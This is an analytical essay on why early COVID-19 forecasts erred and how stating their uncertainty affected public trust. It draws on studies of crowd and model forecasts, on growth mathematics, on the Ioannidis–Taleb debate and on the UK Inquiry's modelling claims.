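The Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, argues that even a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would have justified quarantine and social distancing in February. One forecaster similarly told UnHerd that a government should prepare for the 95% outcome rather than the 50% one. The reasoning is that a measure costing C that would prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the possible loss is therefore worth taking when the probability of that loss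 is 2%.

This is convincing for cheap precautions, such as ordering more tests, but less so for closing a country's schools and businesses, because C is then very large and the post does not estimate it. A government that acts on every 10% risk will act unnecessarily nine times out of ten. The post mentions a prediction of a million Ebola cases in 2014, but there turned out to be about 30,000. A wide interval is good enough only when the same action makes sense across most of it.

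### Human forecasts against models

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared the combined forecast of volunteers with an ensemble of models from October 2020 to March 2021. The volunteers, many of them researchers, forecast weekly cases and deaths through a web application. Two weeks ahead, their combined forecast scored 11% better than the ensemble for cases and 26% worse for deaths (relative scores of 0.89 and 1.26).

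When German cases peaked in November, the volunteers adjusted fastest, possibly because they knew about new restrictions and stricter rules for testing. The models probably did better on deaths because they can calculate the delay between reported cases and deaths, which most people can only guess. But a typical crowd forecast combined predictions from just six people, and the only two who took part every week were members of the research team.

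The volunteers were also badly overconfident about cases. Their 90% intervals contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead, probably in part because Bosse and colleagues averaged the ends of people's intervals instead of using a linear pool. With the three invented experts, averaging gives a range of 3,667 to 4,667, which is no wider than one person's range and misses an outcome of 3,500.

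*Navigating Uncertainty* (Bosse, 2024) describes a British follow-up in which people did about as well as an ensemble of models, and self-described experts did not do much better than the others. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reports that pooled human forecasts often beat models, though some of the team worked for forecasting companies. None of this evidence comes from the first weeks of a new disease. An earlier study that Bosse and colleagues cite is closer, because it included an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease largely new to the region. People did slightly worse than models on that outbreak, though they beat models at forecasting two American flu seasons.

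### Forecasting platforms in early 2020

The company Good Judgment employs "superforecasters", people it selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Winton Centre's *New blog*, on 20 February 2020 a group of them gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases a month later, and two weeks after that they saw no reason to change their estimate. Good Judgment Open, the company's public site, ran the same question under the title *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). The count passed 200,000 on 19 March, so the correct answer was "More than 200,000".

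*'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020), published in TIME, nevertheless counts the forecast as a success, because the superforecasters had expected 100,000 to 200,000 cases and the world passed 200,000 only a day before the deadline. They got the rough size right, but they had given the actual outcome a probability of 3%. The near miss doesn't justify that number, since they could have given a higher one.

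A second question, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus* (2020), opened on 21 February and asked about deaths by 1 June. It closed on 15 March, 11 weeks early, because deaths had already passed 5,500 and the site offered no higher range. Even good forecasters could not have used it to warn that deaths might reach 50,000 or 500,000.

Larger sets of questions give a better picture of forecasting platforms. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. The study used the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The combined forecast scored 0.238, while giving every answer the same probability scored 0.460.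 The median volunteer did no better than this even split, and no volunteer beat the combined forecast. Most of these questions closed before COVID-19 spread widely, so they provide little evidence about forecasting a new disease.

The forecasting website Metaculus compared its users with McAndrew and Reich's experts on eight questions from April and May 2020. On four questions with a choice of ranges, its users had an average Brier score of 0.30, against 0.66 for the experts. On the other four, its users' median forecasts were off by 11% on average and the experts' by 26%. Metaculus left out an ambiguously worded ninth question, on which its users did worse than the experts.

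Most of the second gap comes from one question, about daily cases in Georgia. The experts forecast 1,044 if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it did not. Metaculus scored the first forecast and found an error of 58%. McAndrew and Reich judged that events were closer to the second, which was off by 18%. Without this question, the average errors are 13% for Metaculus and 15% for the experts.

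### Social scientists on social change

*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, how American society would change during the pandemic. The scientists answered in April and May 2020, and 394 ordinary Americans answered the same questions. After six months, the researchers had reliable data on ten topics, such as depression, trust and violent crime.

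The scientists predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. At 12 months, with data on five subjects, they were right 35.1% of the time. They did no better than the public, and specialists in a subject did no better than other scientists. Results varied greatly by subject. At six months, 89% of the scientists were right about depression but only 17% about loneliness. With so few subjects, one or two surprises could change the average a lot, so the scientists' true accuracy is less certain than the finding that they had no advantage over the public.

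Unpredictable events only partly explain the errors. In the autumn, Hutcherson and colleagues asked another group of scientists what had already changed over the previous six months, and those scientists were right only 51.9% of the time. Epidemiologists at least had case counts and estimates of the infection fatality rate, whereas most of the data on social change did not yet exist or had not been published.

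### The advisers nobody surveyed

The surveys do not show how the few scientists who advised governments would have scored. These scientists saw data earlier, ran their own models and argued with one another before giving advice, all of which might have made them more accurate. Recchia and colleagues cite a study that found intelligence analysts underconfident in their official reports, perhaps because their superiors held them to account. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts who often advised policymakers or spoke to the media were more overconfident than others. Either finding could apply to the scientists on SAGE.

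We cannot score the advisers from their official statements in March 2020. US government scientists announced on 31 March that the virus might kill 100,000 to 240,000 Americans, and more than 240,000 had died by the end of the year. But they gave no probability for that range, and SAGE gave none for its doubling times. We would need the probabilities that each adviser privately believed at the time.

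## Mathematical limits on early forecasts

Some early errors came from choices a team could have made differently, such as relying on slow growth in Wuhan. Others followed from the mathematics of growth, and a better team with the same data would have made them too.

### How an error in the growth rate spreads

While almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow from a starting number X₀ at a daily rate r, so after t days there are X₀e^{rt} of them. If a forecaster's estimate of the rate is too high by Δr, the forecast exceeds the true number by a factor of

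$$\frac{X_0\, e^{(r+\Delta r)t}}{X_0\, e^{rt}} = e^{\Delta r\, t}$$

If an exponential forecast starts from the right number but uses the wrong growth rate, the ratio of the forecast to the true value depends only on the size of the rate error and how far ahead the forecast looks, because the starting number and the true rate cancel. An error in the starting number multiplies the forecast by the same factor at every date.

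Suppose infections double every four days, which is a growth rate r of 0.173 per day, and the forecaster knows r to within 0.03. The doubling time then lies between 3.4 and 4.8 days. British estimates in mid-March 2020 covered a wider range.

| Days ahead | Lowest growth | Central growth | Highest growth | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 4.1-fold | 1.5 |
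| 14 | 7-fold | 11-fold | 17-fold | 2.3 |
| 28 | 55-fold | 128-fold | 297-fold | 5.4 |
| 42 | 410-fold | 1,450-fold | 5,100-fold | 12 |

The range is also lopsided. At 28 days, the average of the lowest and highest figures is 176, 37% above the central figure. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) concludes more generally that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected number of deaths.

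A better estimate of the growth rate r delays large forecast errors but does not prevent them. If the estimate is off by 0.03 per day, the forecast is off by a factor of two after 23 days. Halving the error in r extends that to 46 days.

A better estimate of the growth rate r takes time. If daily counts scatter randomly by about 20% around a smooth exponential, one week of counts gives a 95% confidence interval for r of about ±0.074, and two weeks narrows it to ±0.026. The epidemic more than triples during the extra week. More counts don't help if the errors are all in the same direction. If the share of infections detected rises by 5% a day, as it may have in Britain for a week in March, the estimated r is too high by about 0.05 for as long as the rise lasts.

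Chance sets a separate limit. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that are dying out because R is below 1, and assumes the forecaster knows every rate exactly. Even then, for an outbreak that starts from one case, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean unless R is below about 0.41. With 100 separate chains of infection, the standard deviation is a tenth as large relative to the mean, so chance explains little about forecasts for Britain in mid-March, when thousands of people had the virus.

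### One early curve, several epidemics

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) concludes that nobody can precisely forecast an epidemic's peak while cases are still rising.

They added a lockdown to a simple compartment model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p, because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules. As before, each infectious person would infect β others a day in an unconfined population and stops being infectious at rate γ. As long as only a small share of the population has caught the virus, infections t days into the lockdown grow at the rate

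$$g(t) = \beta\,\frac{p + q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}{p+q} - \gamma$$

The fraction is the share of people not in confinement, which falls from 1 towards p/(p+q). The peak comes when g reaches zero:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\frac{\beta q}{\gamma(p+q) - \beta p}$$

If βp is larger than γ(p+q), the lockdown never brings infections to a peak. It slows the epidemic, but infections keep rising until enough people are immune. Growth slows at first whether or not the lockdown will produce a peak, so an early slowdown does not show that it will succeed. When the two terms in the denominator are nearly equal, a tiny change in p moves the peak by weeks or removes it.

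The next table applies these formulas with typical values from the team's fit to Spanish data (β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062) and varies only p. Eighteen days is the time from Spain's school closures on 11 March to the last day of data in the fit.

| Daily rate of leaving confinement (p) | Growth in active cases by day 18 | Growth by day 90 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70-fold | 210-fold | Day 54 |
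| 0.003 | 72-fold | 440-fold | Day 87 |
| 0.007 | 76-fold | 1,800-fold | None before widespread immunity |

On day 18 the three epidemics differ by less than 10%, well within the error of any case count in March 2020. By day 90 the largest is almost nine times the size of the smallest and is still growing.

The fit to real Spanish data was just as ambiguous. With counts up to 29 March, the 95% range included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially, and the model gave a 26% chance that cases would peak under the existing lockdown. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong. Even after the peak, in early May, the model's range for when active cases would drop below 1,000 still covered about three months. *Simple framework for real-time forecast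 in a data-limited situation*, on Zika in Brazil, is a little more encouraging, because its estimates of the epidemic's final size settled soon after the turning point.

Castro and colleagues also fitted their model to error-free artificial data and still got a wide range of forecasts. Their conclusion that better data would not solve the problem is slightly too strong. Perfect data from known equations would determine the peak exactly, so the range must come from the statistical method, which allows for some noise. But real data always contain some noise, and the table shows how little is needed to make the peak uncertain.

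An Oxford model published on 26 March 2020 had a similar problem with deaths. Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need for large-scale serological*, surveys, calculated cumulative deaths as

$$\Lambda_t = N \rho\, \theta\, z_{t-\psi}$$

Here N is the population, ρ the share of people vulnerable to severe disease, θ the chance that a vulnerable person who catches the virus dies (about 14%), and z the share of the population that had caught it ψ days earlier (about 17). ρ and z affect the number of deaths only through their product, so a large, mild epidemic and a small, deadly one can produce the same number of deaths.

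Three versions of the model matched British deaths up to 19 March. In two of them, ρ was about 1%, which implied that 36% or 40% of the population had already caught the virus, depending on R0. In the third, ρ was about 0.1%, which implied 68%. The third version fit the same deaths with an epidemic that started only about six days earlier. It implied that the epidemic was nearly over, whereas Imperial's team thought it had barely begun.

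Deaths alone could not settle this in March, but other evidence could have helped. A ρ of 1% implies an IFR of 0.14%, but Imperial's team already had an estimate of 0.9% that drew on tests of repatriated travellers. The third version also caps British deaths at about 9,400 even if everyone catches the virus, but Britain recorded 75,346 by the end of 2020. Lourenço and colleagues rightly asked for antibody surveys, which measure z directly. They were wrong to write in the same abstract that the epidemic had already produced "significant levels of herd immunity", a result they had obtained by assuming a low ρ.

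### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can change what it predicts, because people who hear a frightening one may stay at home. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that *Report 9* may have changed the epidemic through scientific advisers, ministers and the public directly. It calls the last of these more speculative. People in many places cut their contacts before governments told them to, but they may have been reacting to news of cases rather than to any model.

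A forecast can make itself wrong by changing how people behave. Suppose 100,000 people will die if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of F deaths makes people cautious enough to prevent F/2 deaths. The death toll is then 100,000 − F/2. A team that publishes 100,000 will see 50,000 deaths, and critics will say it was wrong by a factor of two. The only forecast that comes true is 66,667, because 100,000 − 66,667/2 = 66,667. Finding that number requires knowing how people will react to the forecast, which nobody knew in March 2020.

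In this example, almost 17,000 more people also die with the accurate forecast than with the wrong one, which might tempt a modeller to exaggerate. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reject that as "wishful modelling". They think a model's effects can count when people judge it afterwards, but not when modellers build it. A practical reason to agree is that, as they suggest, doubts about Imperial's projections may have made the government more reluctant to order the short lockdown its advisers were calling for in autumn 2020.

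Forecasts can also be partly self-fulfilling. If the projection of 510,000 deaths in *Report 9* frightened people into keeping their distance, it made the report's assumptions about compliance more accurate.

Forecasts can still be tested. If a team has published projections for several policies, anyone can score the one closest to what the government did. Friedman and colleagues proposed scoring the predicted difference between two policies instead, but only one of the policies happens, so the outcome under the other can't be observed. The delay between infection and death allows a cleaner test. Most people who will die in the next two weeks have already caught the virus, so reactions to the forecast can't save many of them. A two-week forecast of deaths therefore tests a model's estimates of the epidemic's size and speed, but not its assumptions about policy.

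### Ioannidis against Taleb

If early forecasts are bound to be this uncertain, a government can wait for better data or prepare for the worst. In 2020 two groups debated this choice in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Both thought the forecasters had gone wrong.

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) list forecasts that were badly wrong. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. They blame poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a narrow focus on COVID-19 deaths. Most of these faults have remedies, but Ioannidis and his colleagues call the sensitivity of exponential models "inherently impossible to fix". They want modellers to publish full probability distributions, discard models that perform badly and estimate the harm that restrictions do.

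Taleb and colleagues object to the test itself. In their view, forecasters should not have produced single numbers and critics should not have checked them, because pandemic deaths have a heavy tail. This means that the chance of an event larger than x falls only as a power of x:

$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of past events never converges, no matter how many there are.

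*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The estimated tail exponent α is about 0.62 (1/α = 1.62), so a pandemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. The true mean must be finite because no disease can kill more people than exist, and Cirillo and Taleb estimate it at 7 million.

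The estimate of 1.62 is less certain than the tone of the argument suggests. It rests on the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, and its standard error is 0.52, which puts it only 1.2 standard errors above the value below which the mean is finite. Ioannidis and colleagues add that the sample has "astounding selection bias", since its first epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa dates from 1920. Including the small outbreaks missing from the sample would not change the shape of the tail much, but it would change the estimated chance that a newly detected outbreak will become a catastrophe, which is what a government needs to know.

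Past pandemics also matter less to a forecast once data on the new disease arrive. By mid-March 2020, an infection fatality rate of about 1% already ruled out outcomes as severe as the worst past pandemics.

The two sides were closer on the decision itself than they sounded. In June, Taleb (2020) wrote that any uncertainty "should make us follow the most paranoid route". In the version finished in late July, he and his co-authors wrote that this holds "under some conditions", and limited it to risks that multiply and threaten whole societies. Ioannidis and colleagues accept "better-safe-than-sorry" measures until scientists have learned how a new disease behaves, but they disagree with Taleb about cost. A seat belt costs almost nothing, they write, while a long lockdown may be like fire insurance that costs more than the house.

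Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts but added that forecasting whole distributions is "really hard". He pointed out that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. The death count had reached 107,000 by the end of May.

### The costs of acting and waiting

The table below tests both positions with invented figures. Two weeks of restrictions do 10 units of harm. A mild disease does negligible harm. Existing infections will do 10 units of harm if the disease is severe and 100 if it is catastrophic. Infections stay level under restrictions but grow 11-fold during two weeks of waiting, assuming they double every four days.

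| Decision | Mild (94% likely) | Severe (5%) | Catastrophic (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now, review in two weeks | 10 | 20 | 110 | 11.5 |
| Wait two weeks for data | 0 | 110 | 1,100 | 16.5 |

Taleb is right that an unlikely catastrophe can determine which policy is better. A government that planned for the most likely outcome would wait, but waiting has a higher average loss than restricting. Two-thirds of the average loss from waiting comes from the catastrophic outcome, which has a 1% chance. Without that outcome, waiting would be better, with a loss of 5.5 compared with 10.5 for restricting.

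But restrictions are the better choice only if two weeks of them do less than 15 units of harm, so Ioannidis is right that the harm they do matters too. If tests rule out a catastrophe during the first two weeks, the expected harm over the next two is 10.5 with restrictions and 5.5 without, and the government should lift them. If tests confirm that the disease is severe, the figures are 20 with restrictions and 110 without, and the government should keep them. On these numbers, Taleb's advice suits the first two weeks and Ioannidis's suits the weeks after, provided that somebody uses the first two weeks to collect the data.

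The weak point in the case for restricting is the assumed 1% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10.6 from restricting and 6.6 from waiting, and no early data can reliably distinguish those two probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) raise this problem in *False Dichotomy Alert*, responding to Taleb, who had dismissed Tetlock's work on superforecasters as a "masquerade". They argue that anyone who decides which threats deserve precaution is already judging how probable they are, so it is worth trying to judge better. Taleb's side replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that yes-or-no forecasts are mathematically inadequate for events like COVID-19. The table partly supports that reply, since a 6% chance of "severe or worse" does not show how much of the danger lies in the last column.

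Tetlock and colleagues also illustrate how false alarms increase as forecasters try to catch more threats, using hypothetical curves based roughly on their forecasting contests. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would wrongly flag 16% of harmless events and ordinary forecasters 31%. To catch 99%, superforecasters would wrongly flag 90% and ordinary forecasters 96%. Skill helps much less when a government insists on missing almost no threats, and the main question becomes how cheap and reversible it can make its first response.

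### Errors that the mathematics does not excuse

Exponential growth cannot explain large errors in one-day forecasts. An error of 0.03 in r changes a one-day forecast by only 3%, so IHME's poor forecasts of next-day deaths need another explanation, as Ioannidis and colleagues also note. The formula shows how much error a wrong growth rate causes, but it doesn't explain why SAGE used a doubling time of five to seven days.

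Narrow intervals were also partly avoidable. Picard and Osthus (2022), in *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models*, checked 20 models that forecast American deaths a week ahead between June 2020 and March 2021. Outcomes typically fell outside the 95% and 98% intervals three to ten times as often as they should have. They argue that this happened mainly because modellers keep revising a model to fit the data, then calculate its uncertainty as if they had chosen it in advance. They propose widening each new interval according to how far recent forecasts missed. This needs many recent forecasts and errors that don't change quickly, so it would not have worked in March 2020, though teams could still have widened their intervals by judgement. It may also work badly when reported cases are rising or falling fast, which is when Lopez and colleagues found that case forecasts were worst.

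A proof that some error is unavoidable does not show whether all of a particular team's error was unavoidable. To judge whether Imperial's team should have tried an R0 above 2.6 in *Report 9*, for example, one would need to know which British hospital data the team had by 16 March and how well a higher value would have fitted those data.

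## How uncertainty was stated and how people responded

Even when error is unavoidable, the people who publish an estimate can choose how to describe its uncertainty. Officials and scientists often leave the uncertainty out because they expect that stating it would reduce public trust. Several teams have tested whether it does in randomised experiments, some during the first months of the pandemic.

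### Ranges and verbal caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that compared two ways of stating uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text built around one number, such as Britain's 1,484,000 unemployed. Some saw only the number, while others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence warning that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the range and no caveat was not statistically significant.

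The table shows pooled results from the four online experiments. Each effect is the difference between group averages, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect compared with giving the number alone | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
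| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article about unemployment, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the figure of 3.9% noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

In one experiment, small differences in wording affected how people responded to uncertainty. The word "estimated" alone did not make a number seem any less certain. When people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, including a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust. Trust did fall significantly when the range was given without the central figure, or when it was written as "±99,000".

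*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to uncertainty in COVID-19 statistics. Between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number slightly, if at all, and did not affect trust in the people who produced it. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that ranges had similarly little effect on trust in projections of future deaths. Saying that a figure was uncertain, without saying by how much, could lower trust in both the figure and its source.

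### Where the results conflict

In some experiments, stating uncertainty reduced trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than did people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two trials. In the Norwegian trial, a margin of error combined with a plain-language caveat made the information seem less trustworthy. The drop in the American trial was much smaller and not statistically significant.

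People's existing beliefs may explain some of the disagreement. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 601 Americans on vaccine safety and 1,001 on hurricanes. A caveat lowered trust among people whose beliefs the evidence supported and raised it among those whose beliefs it contradicted. Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in attitudes to immigration and found none, though the text they used was less contentious.

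The meta-analysis *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect, and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Opposite reactions in different people could still have averaged out to near zero. Most of the studies also used fictitious communicators, so a real agency with a history of mistakes might get a different response. Still, there is little evidence that giving a range badly damages trust.

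### Warnings that later change

Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. According to the university's summary, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), alarming language, such as a magazine article's description of Georgia's reopening as an "experiment in human sacrifice", raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. A quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, disparaged the models lowered support by 13%. Criticism from Republicans did not lower support, apparently because people expected Republicans to criticize the models. It is unclear from the summary whether these figures are percentages or percentage points.

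The summary's title is misleading, because the sensational message increased support in the experiment. The case for long-term harm comes from another result, in which people who read that scientists had reversed their predictions tended to trust science less (Dolan, 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*).

Later experiments tested whether an early caveat reduces that loss. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the finding changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from Batteux and colleagues about a government representative and vaccine efficacy.

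A caveat may therefore make a warning less persuasive at first but protect trust if the warning turns out to be wrong. That makes caveats worth including in the first weeks of an outbreak, when a forecaster's estimates will almost certainly change, as SAGE's estimate of the doubling time did in March 2020. But the range must be wide enough to usually contain the outcome. People in these experiments rated a range once, whereas anyone who followed IHME's forecasts could see the next day's deaths fall outside its 95% intervals.

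### Charts and perceived risk

Charts of the same data can leave people with different impressions of the danger. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed charts of COVID-19 deaths from the US Forecast Hub to 2,549 people in California and New York. Each person rated the risk to themselves and others on seven-point scales before and after seeing one chart.

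In October 2020, charts of total deaths raised Californians' ratings, while charts of weekly deaths had little effect. The direction of the line probably explains most of the difference, since weekly deaths were falling at the time and a running total can't fall. In December, when weekly deaths in California were rising steeply, the weekly charts raised ratings too.

The way a chart showed uncertainty also affected ratings. In December, a chart with six separate forecasts raised average ratings by 0.41 points. Shaded intervals, blurred bands and a chart with no forecast raised them by 0.19 to 0.26. In October, a 50% interval on a chart of falling weekly deaths slightly lowered average ratings.

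These changes are modest. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiments cannot show which chart gave people the most accurate idea of the risk. Padilla and colleagues nevertheless advise communicators to choose a format "tailored to their desired public response". An agency following this advice could pick the most frightening chart, which is hard to reconcile with informing people.

### From survey answers to decisions

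How much people trust a message is an imperfect guide to what they will support or do. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an April 2021 experiment with 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read a persuasive text adapted from the health service's website, and others read a balanced one that included side effects and uncertainties. Average trust was 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more. In a second experiment, on nuclear power, people trusted the balanced text more, but the persuasive one produced stronger support for nuclear power.

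*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes experiments that raised or lowered people's trust in science. The experiments found no effect on people's intentions to protect their health, although in one of them the two groups' trust differed by 0.47 standard deviations. Uncertainty can still change intentions directly. In the Norwegian and American trials, people who learned that the evidence was uncertain were less likely to say they would wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. That may be a sensible response to weak evidence rather than a failure of communication.

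Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, measured something closer to behaviour than stated intentions. They found that scientific claims spread less online when the wording expresses uncertainty. A forecast that states its uncertainty may therefore keep its readers' trust but reach fewer people.

This evidence is even weaker for ministers, because most participants were members of the public who read one short text. A minister hears from the same advisers repeatedly, can question them and has to make a decision. Trust ratings also don't measure whether a minister notices that different parts of the range call for different decisions, which matters most. Even a minister who fully trusts a wide range may treat it as a reason to wait.

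### The slide of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020, Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, presented slides shortly before Johnson announced new restrictions for England. One slide included a projection of up to 4,000 deaths a day.

England and Wales had registered about 1,400 COVID-19 deaths in the previous week, or 200 a day. Reaching 4,000 a day would have taken a 20-fold rise, a little more than four doublings. The projection cannot be tested against later deaths because new restrictions began on 5 November.

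Anyone can partly test a projection that is a few weeks old by comparing its first weeks with what happened. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), the microbiologist Simon Clarke complained that "already out of date modelling projections" had "muddied the waters". He also recalled that critics had attacked Whitty in September for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Deaths reached that level about two weeks early, so the warning had been too mild, yet the slide with the outdated projections gave people a reason to think the scientists were exaggerating.

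The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, criticised how the government had published the figures. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, of 5 November, notes that the sources for the slides appeared three days after the slides. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, told a parliamentary committee that data quoted in public should be available to everyone, with an explanation of their context and sources. In his reply, Vallance agreed that timely publication was "of great importance". On 9 November, Lord Lilley asked the government in the House of Lords about reports that it had reissued charts of projected daily deaths (Hansard, 2020).

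The delay mattered because outsiders could not check the assumptions until after the government had announced its decision. But faster publication would not have fixed the slide, and a prediction interval would not have fixed it either if the model behind it was out of date. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, argues more generally that advisers should not give policymakers raw model output as if it were a direct projection.

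### The claim of 23,000 fewer deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry made a similar mistake about the past. In the executive summary of its report on the government's decisions, it claimed that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues. The Inquiry calculated the 23,000 by subtracting the model's estimate of deaths with the earlier lockdown from the actual number.

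On 19 February 2026, Humpherson (2026) objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the result was. The second objection was that the summary risked misleading readers about the counterfactual, the course of events that the model had simulated. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that, in the model, both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March came a week earlier, but a reader of the summary would assume that only the lockdown did.

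An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose infections double every four days until the voluntary measures begin, and halve every two weeks under lockdown. The table gives the reduction in total infections.

| Effect of the voluntary measures | Both moved a week earlier | Only the lockdown moved |
|---|---|---|
| Infections double every seven days | 70% | 54% |
| Infections stop growing | 70% | 21% |

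Moving both measures earlier removes a week of unchecked growth, so the benefit is the same however well the voluntary measures worked. Moving only the lockdown earlier replaces the week of voluntary measures, so the benefit is much smaller if those measures were already working. The second column is therefore the relevant one for judging whether compulsion was necessary, but the Inquiry's figure belongs in the first. The published 48% is also well below the example's 70%, presumably because the detailed model had slower growth in the week that was removed, or included deaths that earlier measures would not have prevented.

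Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied to the regulator in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and pointed out that the main report used "estimated" and "could have". He promised stronger checks on the statistics in future summaries and said the Inquiry would publish his letter beside the report, but he did not offer to rewrite the sentence.

The Inquiry also kept its finding that the government should have imposed a mandatory lockdown a week earlier, and that this would have saved many thousands of lives. Connah wrote that the finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model. The regulator had not questioned it. Connah also noted that the paper had not made clear that its counterfactual accounted for the voluntary measures, and said that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". His reply is a reasonable defence of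 the broader finding but not of the number, which still comes from a different comparison than the one in the summary.

Connah treated the problem mainly as one of uncertainty, but Humpherson had distinguished uncertainty that an interval can express from uncertainty about assumptions. An interval around the 48% would not cover the chance that people would have reacted differently to restrictions imposed a week earlier, when fewer people had died. It also cannot correct a mistaken description of what the model simulated.

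Uncertainty about assumptions is harder to communicate. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people who saw a label describing the evidence as low or uncertain in quality trusted and used the information less. Giving a reason for the label did not help. Modellers can replace some of that general warning with numbers by rerunning a model under different assumptions.

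A more accurate version of the Inquiry's sentence would be:

One model estimates that England would have had about 23,000 (48%) fewer COVID-19 deaths by 1 July 2020 if the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March had both begun a week earlier. This assumes that people would have responded in the same way. The true difference could be considerably larger or smaller, and the estimate does not show the effect of starting only the lockdown earlier.

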